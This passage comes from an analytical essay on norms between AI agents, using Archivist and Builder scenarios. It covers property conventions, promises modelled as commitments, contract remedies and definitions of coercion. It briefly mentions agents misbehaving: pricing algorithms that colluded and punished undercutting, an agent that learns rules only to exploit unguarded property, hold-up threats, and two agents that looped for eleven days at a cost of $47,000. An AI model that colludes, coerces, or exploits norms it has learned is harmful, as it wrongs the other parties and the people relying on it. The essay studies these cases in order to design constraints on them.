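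Critch responded that if a controller constantly redirects an agent's output, the boundary should be drawn around the larger system, and taking things within that system is not stealing. He also denied having started from human morality. While working on a mathematical description of agents' boundaries, which he had earlier proposed adding to bargaining theory, he noticed that agents persist where others tend to respect those boundaries. He used "stealing" because it was the nearest English word for taking something out across a boundary.

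The criticism weakens the claim about all possible civilisations more than it weakens the case for a rule between Archivist and Builder, which do have different values. But half of the criticism still applies on the site, because if Builder can copy itself to work every hall it seizes, it gains more from conquest than a human thief could.

Critch largely accepts another objection, that his definition makes the answer obvious. He wants the starting argument to be nearly trivial so that everyone can expect everyone else to see it. But this means the answer settles very little about particular boundaries. In a society with the reverse convention, everyone would expect newcomers to take over what they find. Under Critch's definition, a newcomer that did so would not be stealing, but a possessor that refused to leave might be. That society could agree with ours that stealing is bad and still disagree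 about nearly every case. Critch intends the definition to fit any property regime, so Archivist and Builder still need another way to settle who controls the north wall.

### Property in laboratory economies

Experimenters have watched people work out shared boundaries. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) describes a small computer economy in which people could produce goods, trade them, or take them from each other at no cost. *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) reports that in experiments of this type, players earn cash for the red and blue items that end up in their on-screen houses, and the instructions avoid moral language. The players can talk in a chat room, but nobody enforces anything.

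Property emerged only in some of these economies, where people formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the rest that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then did not steal. Results were worse on average when players could pay for private protection. These findings fit Hume's account, but they also show that a convention can fail to appear even when everyone would gain from it.

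A follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010), used software agents to predict what people would do once property was no longer protected. The agents returned favours and improved their production by trial and error, and Kimbrough had tuned them to behave like people in an economy with protected property. The predictions failed because in five of six sessions the human players invented a convention of "mutual taking", which turned theft into a form of trade. When Kimbrough made the same convention available to the agents, they adopted it and matched the humans again. The result supports Critch's decision to define stealing by upset expectations, since these players regularly took each other's goods as an accepted form of trade.

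*Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) compared groups that could exchange free-form messages with groups that could not. With messages, most people put far less effort into theft and most groups became much more productive. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson) found that people who had been through a period of unenforced property rights were worse at building the relationships they needed for long-distance trade. A protocol may therefore be harder to establish after several months of raiding than if it is in force from the first day.

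Fabbri and colleagues tested the hawk–dove model directly, with 474 participants in groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired people within each group to compete for 50 tokens, and a fight cost more than the tokens were worth. The experimenters varied what distinguished the two players.

- In one version the computer gave the tokens to one of them at random.
- In two others the players competed for them, either by moving sliders on the screen or by hunting for a hidden code.
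- In another, nobody held the tokens, and the computer randomly labelled one player red and the other blue.
- In the last, the players earned their colours in the code hunt, again with nobody holding the tokens.

In theory, a group can use any visible difference to decide who yields, so it could settle on "red fights, blue yields" as easily as on "possessors fight". In practice, only one of the 15 groups with random colours showed a clear pattern. When someone held the tokens, people coordinated on the possessor fighting and the other person yielding, never the reverse. They did so most reliably when the possessor had worked for the tokens, and colours worked nearly as well when they were earned.

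The participants, mostly university students, had grown up with property law and may have applied its rules. Software agents from different makers might not find possession or effort salient. They could use a colour just as easily if the protocol specified it, so a published rule is more useful to them than to people who already share a culture.

### Agents that infer the rules

An agent that arrives late may have to learn the rules by watching. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that do this in a simulated orchard. The agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, and each agent has a marked territory. A newcomer starts with 68 possible rules, gives each a 5% chance of being in force, and assumes that the other agents follow a shared set. Whenever another agent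 passes up an apple it would have benefited from eating, the newcomer raises its estimate that a rule forbids taking that apple.

The same reasoning works for bricks. Suppose Archivist wonders whether there is a rule against taking bricks from marked halls. Builder would walk past loose bricks 20% of the time if there were no rule and 90% of the time if there were one, so each time Builder walks past, the odds in favour of the rule rise by a factor of 4.5. If Archivist starts out giving the rule a 5% probability, four such observations raise it to about 96%, just over the 95% at which the learner in the orchard begins to obey. But Builder learns nothing by watching Archivist walk past the same bricks, because Archivist doesn't want them and would leave them there with or without a rule. This problem didn't arise in the orchard, where every agent liked apples. When values differ, a learner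 must know what the others want before it can tell whether they are following a rule.

In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules for 300 steps. By the end it had accepted 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with true ones. Others arose by coincidence. Because the agents kept cleaning the river, it never got very dirty, and newcomers wrongly concluded that nobody may move when it is more than 55% dirty. The newcomer also saw only a 40% chance that farmers must pay cleaners, which was a real rule. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so it looked as if there was no such rule.

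Watching others is a better way to learn boundaries than to learn obligations. When agents died and novices replaced them, a ban on overpicking apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, while duties such as cleaning the river died out even with lifespans of 600. This is because everyone visibly obeys a prohibition all the time, whereas only a few agents have a given duty and it comes up only occasionally.

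Groups made up entirely of novices also came to share rules, though often pointless ones. In about 6 of 13 runs, the agents agreed that nobody may move while facing east. A rule against entering another's territory emerged in about 4. The experimenters had drawn the territories in advance, so the agents only had to discover that the boundaries mattered. The agents were also built to want to obey whatever rules they found, because breaking a prohibition reduced their reward by the value of an apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment for later work. A version of Builder without this built-in reason to obey could learn the rule perfectly and use it to predict where bricks would be unguarded.

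Later research has turned to language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reviews studies in which language models reached conventions without central coordination. It also proposes three tests of whether a group of agents really has a norm. First, behaviour must become more uniform. Second, the uniformity must depend, at least at first, on how the agents reward or punish each other. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end in different patterns. The orchard agents would have trouble with the second test because they could not reward or punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge also object that much of the work on language models states the stakes in the prompt, which reveals little about what the models would enforce on their own.

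### Who holds what at the start

A convention can be stable and still be bad for one side. In the hawk–dove example, each agent averaged 2 because each arrived first half the time. Suppose Archivist had reached every hall before Builder was switched on. Archivist would get 4 in each meeting and Builder 0, and Builder would still do better to yield than to fight and get −3. The convention can survive very unequal holdings, but Fabbri and colleagues mention a limit that biologists call the "desperado effect", where agents that always lose eventually have no reason to respect possession. If Builder would shut down without a hall, and it values shutting down at −5, fighting becomes the better choice.

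Hume accepted that people would start by keeping what they had, though he thought it would be better if everyone held the things that suited them best. He expected a rule requiring that to cause endless disputes about what suits whom. His argument is stronger for agents with different values, since Archivist and Builder will never agree on the best use of a record hall. But letting agents keep what they have rewards whoever grabbed the most before the rule took effect.

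The philosopher John Locke instead based ownership on labour. *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights* (Eswaran and Neary, 2011) suggests that natural selection gave humans a sense of owning what they were first to possess or had produced themselves, because it helped them in contests with rivals. In the experiments in *Thou shalt not steal* (Faillo et al., 2018), people took a lot from others when nobody could enforce property rights, but took less when the owner had worked for the property. On the site, a labour rule would raise the same problem as the seam of clay, because Archivist could acquire nothing unless work such as cataloguing counted as labour.

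Conventions can divide a gain just as arbitrarily. Anagnou and Salge describe survey data from more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers share the crop. Nearly everyone in a village split the crop the same way, but the split differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. A convention may also benefit its members at the expense of outsiders. In one simulated market, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars.

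Archivist and Builder could instead draw lots for the halls before either moves in. Each would have an equal chance, but both would need to respect a result that neither had earned. People in Fabbri's experiment coordinated slightly less well when the computer handed out the tokens at random, but a program can follow the result of a draw as strictly as any other rule if both sides agreed to the draw beforehand.

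## Promises and obligations

An agreement to accept the result of a draw is useful only if it still binds the agent that loses. Conventions about possession don't help much, because they develop from recurring situations, and Archivist and Builder will draw lots for the halls only once. Agents therefore also need promises, which let them create new duties for a single occasion.

For example, Archivist wants to scan the fallen bricks of the north wall where they lie before Builder removes them. The bricks are in one of Archivist's halls under an unsafe roof, and only Builder has props. So Archivist offers to finish the scan and clear the bricks for removal by day 20 if Builder props the roof by day 10.

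### Plans, promises and duties

Builder might hear several different things about day 20, and they do not bind Archivist equally.

- A prediction: "The weather will stay dry until day 20." In *A static Theory of Promises*, the computer scientists Bergstra and Burgess (2008) distinguish predictions from promises by the speaker's part in the outcome. If it rains, Archivist may lose credibility as a forecaster, but it had no duty to keep the site dry.
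- A statement of intent: "I plan to finish the scan by day 20." Archivist can still change its plan.
- A promise: "If you prop the roof by day 10, I will clear the bricks by day 20, and you can rely on that." This gives Builder an assurance and a claim.
- A commitment: the obligation that the protocol records once Archivist has promised. The promise is an act on one day, while the commitment lasts until something ends it.
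- An obligation that nobody chose: Archivist must not drop rubble on Builder's machines, whatever it has or hasn't promised. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of Andy, who damages someone's car in a parking lot. If he had borrowed the car, he might have pledged to repair any damage. If not, he may still have to repair it because his society expects that of people.

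Bergstra and Burgess use the words differently, calling any announced intention a promise and a private decision a commitment. Builder can't see Archivist's private decisions, so a shared register needs the public sense of "commitment". It also needs separate messages for plans and promises, because if every announced plan were binding, Archivist would have a reason to keep its plans secret.

Committing to a fact differs from committing to an action. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) points out that a stock quote may commit a trader to the statement that this is the price, or to selling at that price. Similarly, when Archivist says "the bricks are clear", it commits to a fact. If the statement is false and Builder moves the bricks, Archivist should not be able to claim for the lost record.

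### Why a duty needs a creditor

A directed obligation names a debtor and a creditor, which makes it a duty with a matching claim in Hohfeld's sense. A register containing only the rule "it is obligatory that someone scans the bricks" would not identify who has to scan them, who may complain if nobody does, or who receives compensation. "Archivist must scan the bricks" identifies only who has to scan them.

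The creditor matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the scanner starts to shake the rest of the wall loose, and both agents would rather stop. If Archivist owes the scan to Builder, Builder can release Archivist from the obligation. But Singh notes that nobody has the standing to release an agent from an "ought" that has neither a creditor nor a group behind it. If a duty is general, such as keeping the access road clear, the group of all parties can be the creditor.

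The creditor doesn't have to be the one who benefits. Archivist might promise Builder to keep the catalogue open to outside readers. The readers would benefit, but Builder would hold the claim and could give it up, so a reader who depends on the catalogue should ask for a claim of its own.

Directed duties also handle conflicts better. Standard logics of obligation do not allow both p and not-p to be obligatory. But Archivist could promise one agent that it will run the scanner on day 12 and another that it will leave the scanner off that day. Singh's consistency rule excludes contradictory commitments only between the same debtor and creditor, so both promises stand. Archivist will break one of them and owe a remedy to the agent to whom it made that promise.

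### Singh's commitments

Singh writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. The promise about the bricks becomes C(Archivist, Builder, roof propped by day 10, bricks cleared by day 20). His 1999 version also names the group that supplies the rules and settles disputes.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
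|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | Brings the commitment into force |
| Detach | Nobody has to; it happens when the condition becomes true | Makes the commitment unconditional |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor, by bringing about the result | Ends the commitment as kept |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | Withdraws the commitment |
| Release | The creditor or the group | Lets the debtor off |
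| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Gives the claim to a new creditor |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Moves the duty to a new debtor |

The last row follows the 1999 paper. In Singh's 2025 lecture slides, the old debtor instead makes another party accountable and may remain liable too. A protocol could combine the two approaches by requiring the new debtor's agreement and keeping the old debtor liable until the creditor releases it. Otherwise, Archivist could pass its obligation to provide the scan to a contractor that had never agreed to take it on, or to one that Builder had no reason to trust.

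### One promise from start to finish

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) names the states a commitment passes through. The promise about the bricks might go as follows.

- Day 0. Archivist creates the commitment, which is now conditional. Builder has no duty to prop the roof. If it doesn't, the commitment expires on day 10 and nobody has broken anything. Archivist can also cancel at this stage without a breach.
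- Day 8. Builder props the roof. The commitment is now detached, and cancelling it would count as a violation.
- Day 12. The scanner breaks. Archivist still owes the result. It could arrange for a contractor to do the scan, suspend its own commitment in the meantime, and reactivate it if the contractor failed.
- Day 20. The bricks are not clear, so the commitment is violated.
- Also day 20. A second commitment detaches. On day 0 Archivist had also created C(Archivist, Builder, first commitment violated, 20 hours of power delivered by day 29). The slides contain a similar clause, under which a seller that fails to ship must refund the price within nine days.
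- Day 23. Builder would rather have the bricks than the power. Archivist creates a new commitment to clear them by day 26, and Builder releases it from the compensation.
- Day 26. Archivist clears the bricks and discharges the new commitment. The violation on day 20 stays in the register, where other agents can take it into account.

This assumes that both agents have the same record. If Archivist had sent a cancellation on day 8, it might have crossed with Builder's report that the roof was propped. Archivist would then believe that it owed nothing, while Builder would believe that it was owed the bricks. Singh proposes that creditors notify debtors when a condition is met. He also treats the resulting unconditional commitment as stronger than the conditional one, so cancelling the conditional one doesn't remove it. Builder would therefore keep its claim to the bricks, since it has already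 done its work.

The deal also worked because Builder was willing to go first. If Builder had offered to prop the roof only after Archivist cleared the bricks, each would have waited indefinitely for the other. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) describes this deadlock between a merchant and a customer. The customer values the goods at $11, the price is $10, and parting with the goods costs the merchant $9. Each would gain $1 from the trade, but neither wants to move first.

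The customer could instead commit to paying if the merchant commits to delivering. Both would be bound at once, but the customer would owe the money even if the goods never came. Yolum and Singh suggest that the two sides take turns making slightly stronger commitments, so that neither runs much more risk than the other, but some risk remains. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, uses a different theory to reach the same conclusion, that one agent in a circle of conditional promises has to start unconditionally.

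### Burgess's promise theory

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004. It grew out of CFEngine, a program that lets each computer in a data centre maintain its own configuration instead of waiting for commands. The theory is based on one rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Archivist can promise to scan the bricks, but cannot promise that a contractor will scan them or that Builder will wait.

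*Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) defines intent as a persistent and coherent bias in behaviour, so intent does not require a mind. A promise is a signal of that intent and is "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation". Even a door handle makes a promise in this sense, because its shape indicates that it will open the door.

A promise has an effect only if the other side accepts it, and acceptance is itself a promise. If Archivist promises to hand over bricks on days 15 to 20, and Builder promises to collect them on days 18 to 25, the handover can happen only on days 18 to 20. Burgess calls an attempt to obtain cooperation without this arrangement an imposition, and compares it to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it.

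Burgess (2026) concludes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that imposing an obligation does not secure performance, because the agent receiving it decides whether to comply, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. Builder can order Archivist to clear the bricks by day 20, but Archivist may ignore the order or be unable to comply while the scanner is broken. Bergstra and Burgess think a lawgiver would do better to obtain a promise, because an agent knows its own resources and can check a new promise against its others, whereas obligations come from many sources that may not know of each other.

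Burgess is right that a duty doesn't guarantee performance, but it identifies who should compensate for a failure, and the prospect of owing compensation is a reason to perform. He also makes the receiver responsible for relying on a promise, since it could have arranged another supplier. This is sensible in a data centre with many similar servers, but it would be hard on Builder, which has propped the roof and can get the north wall's bricks from nobody else. Burgess separates this causal responsibility from blame, which he leaves to norms and law, so a protocol built on his theory would still need rules for compensation.

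Burgess's theory is more useful on delegation. If a contractor does the scan, Builder needs promises from both the contractor and Archivist, and the contractor needs a promise of access from Archivist. With a chain of intermediaries, the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the chain's length. Burgess notes that in practice people often skip the checks and trust the chain.

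### Who can create a duty

Singh and Burgess largely agree about ordinary promises. In the slides, Singh advises ignoring a commitment that a creditor announces on the debtor's behalf, calling it "delusional". So Builder can't make Archivist owe it something by writing an entry in the register.

Singh and Burgess disagree about whether a promise must be accepted to take effect. For Singh, a professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed at once, even though the student may decline or reply much later. Burgess would say that the offer has no effect until the student accepts. A protocol can use both ideas, one to decide when the promiser is bound and the other to decide when it needs consent to act. Archivist should be bound as soon as it promises, or Builder could not safely plan around the offer. But if Archivist promises to scan Builder's workshop as a favour,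 it still needs Builder's consent to enter.

Promise theory and Singh also differ over how to judge whether a promise was kept. In promise theory, each observer makes its own assessment. Singh wants the result judged by the state of the world, unless the agents committed to something about a state of mind. His example is the difference between making the sky green and making it appear green to the creditor. For Archivist and Builder, "scanned to one millimetre" is a safer term than "scanned to Builder's satisfaction".

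Singh and Burgess differ most on groups. In Singh's scheme, an agent can acquire duties by joining a group or taking on a role, and some of these duties last until it leaves. Burgess regards authority as a convention that depends on voluntary compliance. Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, partly reconcile the two views. They say an imposition is most plausible where its target has promised in advance to accept impositions of that kind. Builder could promise, when it joins, to accept duties that the protocol's rules later assign to it, within stated limits. This promise would not bind an agent that never joined.

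### What the agreement leaves out

In practice, all contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what to do in every case. For example, twenty things that may or may not happen during the scan can combine in more than a million ways.

The slides include a one-page contract to hire two jugglers for a dinner for a total of £160. It deals with low ceilings, rain, alcohol, injured guests and damaged equipment. If the host cancels with at least 24 hours' notice, the jugglers keep £90. The contract doesn't specify what they keep if the host cancels with 23 hours' notice, or what happens if only one juggler turns up.

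A protocol can fill such gaps with default terms, which apply unless the parties choose others. Suppose Builder agrees to wait until Archivist has scanned a hall, but they set no date. A default could let Builder set a reasonable deadline after 30 days, so that the wait can't last for years. Courts often try to choose the term that most parties would have wanted, but this is hard when one party measures time in centuries and the other in building seasons. The protocol could instead use a default that disadvantages the better-informed party. If only Archivist knows how long a scan takes, a short default deadline gives it a reason to share that information.

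The protocol also needs to allow for excuses. Letia and Groza, in *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, apply contract law to software agents through rules that other rules can override. Some of these rules, called defeaters, only block a conclusion. For example, a regular customer's short delay in paying may stop the system from concluding that a penalty is due, without establishing that no penalty is due. A storm that closed the site could block the automatic compensation on day 20 until someone worked out whether the storm or the broken scanner caused the delay.

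Parties may want to renegotiate when something unforeseen happens, as they did on day 23. But renegotiation can also be abused. Suppose that propping the roof takes 15 hours of Builder's power, and the bricks are worth 25 hours to it. Once the props are up, Archivist could demand another 24 hours of power before it starts scanning. Builder would do better to agree than to lose the bricks, but it would end up 14 hours worse off than if it had never made the deal. If it foresees this, it won't prop the roof. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Remedies reduce the problem because Builder can refuse the demand and claim compensation.

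### Performance, compensation or release

Suppose the broken scanner increases the time Archivist would have to spend on the scan to 40 hours. Builder has already spent 15 hours on the props. The table compares what a protocol could do.

| Remedy | Cost to Archivist | Builder's overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced performance | 40 | +10 |
| Compensation for the lost bricks | 25 | +10 |
| Compensation for the cost of the props | 15 | 0 |
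| Release without payment | 0 | −15 |

Compensation for the lost bricks leaves Builder as well off as performance would, and saves Archivist 15 hours. It also gives Archivist the right incentive, because Archivist will scan whenever the scan takes fewer hours than the bricks are worth to Builder. If Archivist had to compensate Builder only for the props, it would abandon a 20-hour scan even though the bricks are worth 25 hours. If it could withdraw without compensating Builder, it would have little reason to scan apart from its reputation. But Builder has a reason to exaggerate what the bricks are worth, so the parties might agree on a figure in advance, as they did with the 20 hours.

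Compensation does not work for irreplaceable things such as a record hall. If Builder has promised to leave one standing, Archivist needs an order that stops Builder before it demolishes the hall. Ordering an agent to keep a promise is most practical when the promise is to refrain from an act or to transfer something, since a lock or an entry in the register can enforce it. If Archivist has promised to scan bricks and is forced to do so, it can scan them badly, so the protocol might pay someone else to scan them and charge Archivist.

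Both remedies work only if the debtor still exists. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that many AI agents built on language models run for one task and then disappear, so nobody can usefully punish them individually. The paper proposes limiting an agent's resources and stopping it when it exceeds the limit. It cites two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A cut-off would have limited that loss, but it doesn't help a creditor still waiting for its bricks. The commitment should therefore name a lasting debtor, such as the agent's owner.

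The law is more reluctant to provide a remedy when the creditor gave nothing in return. If Archivist had offered to clear the bricks as a gift, the common law would generally not enforce the promise, though Builder's reliance on it can change this. Letia and Groza allow compensation for what the creditor spent in reliance if the debtor could have foreseen it. For software agents, they treat reliance as foreseeable if the creditor has notified the debtor. Builder, for instance, would have to tell Archivist that it had promised the same bricks to a customer.

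### Why promises bind

A remedy gives Archivist a reason to keep a promise when breaking it would leave Archivist worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether Archivist has any other reason to keep it, and their theories differ in what they require of agents that lack human customs.

Hume thought that promises, like property, depend on a convention. He argued in the *Treatise* that without one, two people could not bind themselves even if they could read each other's minds, because knowing that someone has resolved to act doesn't give that person a duty. Once the convention exists, anyone who says "I promise" risks never being trusted again if they break the promise. John Rawls developed the idea in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), comparing promising to baseball, where nobody can steal a base without the rules of the game. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he added that people who willingly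 benefit from a just practice owe it to the others to do their part.

This view suits a protocol because a specification can create the practice. Archivist and Builder don't need human customs if they both read the "create" message in the same way. Their motives for keeping promises are less certain. Hume's penalty matters to Builder only while it needs others' trust, and Rawls's duty matters to it only if it cares about fairness. The view also doesn't easily explain why Archivist, by breaking a promise, wrongs Builder in particular rather than everyone who keeps the practice going.

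T. M. Scanlon argued that promises can bind people even without a social practice of promising. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined two strangers on opposite banks of a river. One has lost a spear on the far side, and the other a boomerang. The first leads the second to expect an exchange, gets the spear back, and walks away without returning the boomerang. Scanlon held that this is wrong even if neither has heard of promising. His principle is roughly that if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. The duty is owed to the person you assured, and that person can release you from it, as in Singh's scheme.

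Critics find the argument circular. Builder can be confident that Archivist will clear the bricks only if Archivist has a reason to, but the reason is supposed to be Builder's confidence. The compensation clause could break the circle by giving Builder grounds for confidence at the start. A greater difficulty is that Scanlon's theory assumes people capable of moral reflection, as Bergstra and Burgess observe. Builder may understand exactly what Archivist expects and still see no reason to act on it.

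The two views also disagree about a case that a protocol must settle. Suppose Archivist only states a plan to finish by day 20, then sees Builder prop the roof because of it and says nothing. On the practice view, Archivist has promised nothing. Scanlon would probably agree, but he also thought that people should take reasonable care to prevent losses from expectations they have encouraged, so Archivist should at least have warned Builder. A protocol could include this duty by using a reliance notice. Builder would report that it was about to act on the plan, and Archivist would have to either commit to the plan or tell Builder not to count on it.

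## What counts as coercion

When Archivist demanded another 24 hours of power after Builder had propped the roof, Builder had little choice but to agree. The register then has to treat Builder's new promise as binding or void. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear are binding, at least when people make them to save their lives and no ruler forbids it. Most later writers hold that coercion cancels consent. A protocol therefore needs a definition of coercion to decide which promises are binding and to limit what the parties may do to each other after a breach.

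### Nozick's definition

Most later work follows an analysis the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Suppose Builder doesn't want Archivist to scan the east hall. According to the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Builder coerces Archivist into not scanning if and only if all of the following are true.

- Builder aims to keep Archivist from scanning.
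- Builder tells Archivist that it will do something, such as break the scanner, if Archivist scans.
- This would make scanning less attractive to Archivist than not scanning.
- Archivist finds the claim credible.
- Archivist does not scan.
- Part of Archivist's reason is to make it less likely that Builder will break the scanner.

*Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, explains two further conditions. First, the consequence must leave the victim worse off, not just make the act pointless. If a listener says he will turn off his hearing aid unless you stop talking, you have a reason to stop, but you lose nothing by going on. Second, the speaker must have chosen the consequence partly to make the act less attractive, which separates threats from warnings. A factory owner is warning workers if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform them. He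 is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to sway the vote.

Nozick's conditions exclude direct force. If Builder carries off the scanner without making a threat, it has not coerced anyone in his sense. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, rejects this focus on pressure and ties coercion to an agent's ability to enforce its decisions, by force as well as by threats. A protocol has to regulate both force and threats. It should also penalise threats that fail, because the same threat may work on one agent and not on another. But a threat voids a promise only if it worked. Kiener, in *Coercion*, likewise notes that the standard varies with the purpose. A threat to break your window wrongs you, but it would not excuse you for killing someone to save the window.

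### Threats, offers and the baseline

Any threat can be reworded as an offer. "I will break your scanner if you scan" and "I will spare your scanner if you don't" describe the same proposal. Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would be in without it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

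Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline b. In Nozick's best-known example, a man who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if b is the slave's normal day, but a threat if b is what the slave has a right to.

The same thing can happen on the site. Suppose Archivist's generator produces 10 hours of power a day, and Builder has diverted 4 of them every day for months. Builder now proposes to stop for one day in return for a load of bricks. If Archivist refuses, it will have 6 hours. That is no worse than a normal day, so Builder has made an offer if the baseline is what normally happens. But if the baseline is what Archivist has a right to, and it has a right to all 10 hours, the proposal is a threat, because refusing leaves Archivist 4 hours short.

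Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. This gives the right answer for the slave and for Archivist, but it can also set the baseline at what normally happens instead of what is right. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses his example of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, and one day also demands a disagreeable task. Nozick called this a threat, because the addict prefers the usual deal to the morally proper situation, in which nobody sells drugs.

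Some philosophers went further and let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. But on that view, a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity. The problem is worse for agents with very different values. Archivist would prefer a world where Builder never touches a hall, so by that baseline nearly everything Builder proposes would count as a threat.

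Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard treatment, used a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights, and if the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Archivist's demand for 24 hours was a threat by this standard, because Archivist had already promised Builder the bricks and withholding them would leave Builder with less than it had a right to. Without that promise, the same demand would have been an offer.

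### Why the definition can be circular

Wertheimer's test works only once the parties know who has a right to what. Suppose one draft of the register gives the seam of clay to Builder, and another gives it to Archivist. Under the first draft, Archivist coerces Builder if it forces its way in to protect the ground, but Builder can remove Archivist without coercing it. Under the second, the reverse is true. Supporters of either draft, or even of one that gave Builder the whole site, can say they would enforce it without coercion, so that claim gives no reason to choose among them.

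Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, made the same point about human law. If coercion means getting one's way by threatening to violate a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, however it distributes property. This circularity is harmless if the parties have settled the rights on other grounds, such as possession or drawing lots, and then use those rights to judge later threats. They go wrong only if they defend the original distribution by saying that enforcing it coerces nobody.

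Three other definitions might avoid the circle.

**No interaction.** Under this test, Builder threatens Archivist if refusing would leave Archivist worse off than if Builder were absent. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes a related idea, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline". Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer. The no-interaction test works well for the merchant and for the diverted power, since Archivist would have 10 hours if Builder were absent. But under this test, a rescuer who demands a fortune from a drowning man is not threatening him, since he would also drown if the rescuer were absent.

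The test has a larger problem with shared resources. If Builder were absent, Archivist could keep all ten halls and score 22. If Archivist were absent, Builder could dismantle all ten and score 20. A hall can't be both kept and dismantled, so any division leaves at least one of them below its baseline.

**Prior consent.** The baseline could instead be whatever the parties have agreed to. This suits commitments, but the agreement itself might be the result of a threat. If Builder floods Archivist's halls until Archivist joins the protocol, the agreement would be valid under a rule that requires only consent. Checking whether Archivist consented freely requires a definition of coercion that doesn't depend on consent.

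**Physical force alone.** The economist Murray Rothbard thought that only physical violence should count as coercion. An article in Mises Daily presents his objection to a broader definition that would include nagging a spouse, who is free to leave. Sensors could detect most physical force, so Rothbard's definition would suit Szabo's law for robots. But an agent can steal a server's contents with a stolen password, while an owner may need force to recover a stolen machine. Under this definition, only the owner would be using coercion. Banning only the first use of force does not solve the problem. If Archivist walks quietly into Builder's hall and Builder pushes it out, Builder has used force first. Archivist counts as the aggressor only if the hall is already taken to be Builder's.

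For agents on the site, the most workable arrangement is to settle the initial holdings separately and then use agreed rights as the baseline. The no-interaction test can help check whether they agreed freely. An agent's consent is suspect if refusing to join would leave it worse off than if the others were absent. But the test gives no clear answer when members have already claimed what a newcomer needs.

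### Hale's objection to peaceful property

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought that no system of property could be free of coercion.

1. Protecting property involves more than preventing violence. The law also stops people from using an owner's things peacefully.
2. The owner can lift this duty or keep it in force, and can therefore set terms. A buyer pays five cents for permission to eat a bag of peanuts.
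3. No law forbids eating in general, but someone who owns nothing may not eat any particular food without its owner's consent. Nor may that person grow food on anyone's land or use anyone's machines.
4. If the owners all refuse, the person starves. The law of property therefore pressures people without property to work for those who have it.

Hale added that workers also pressure employers by threatening to withhold their labour. Transferring a factory to public officials or a union would only change who constrains people. He did not think calling property coercive condemned it.

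If a third agent, Surveyor, arrives after Archivist and Builder have registered every source of power on the site, it has to accept an owner's terms or shut down, even though nobody attacks it. Describing the protocol as free of coercion would hide this from Surveyor.

*Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay about a 2026 paper of the same name, objects that Hale's reasoning applies equally to people's bodies. The law protects your right to keep your kidneys, so refusing to donate one would coerce a patient who needs it. Hale could accept this, since for him "coercion" carried no blame. But then the word doesn't help us decide which arrangements to criticise. The paper instead proposes accepting that property restricts people and judging how much each restriction matters. That depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one agent controls another. Surveyor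 is much worse off if one owner holds all the power than if ten owners compete to sell it.

Another reply is that restrictions can give people more options overall. Laws against theft remove the option of stealing but make it possible to save and trade. Hale himself accepted that traffic police can make it easier for everyone to move around. This is a reason to have property rules, but it doesn't justify any particular distribution of property. John Locke's condition, that those who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others, is more demanding. A protocol could follow it by reserving some power for agents that arrive later.

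### Six responses to a breach

Suppose Builder takes bricks that it promised to leave until Archivist scanned them. The table shows whether each response counts as coercion under the four definitions.

| Response | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with Builder's rights | Compared with no interaction | Physical force alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse future trade | Yes, if they usually trade | No, unless a contract requires trade | No | No |
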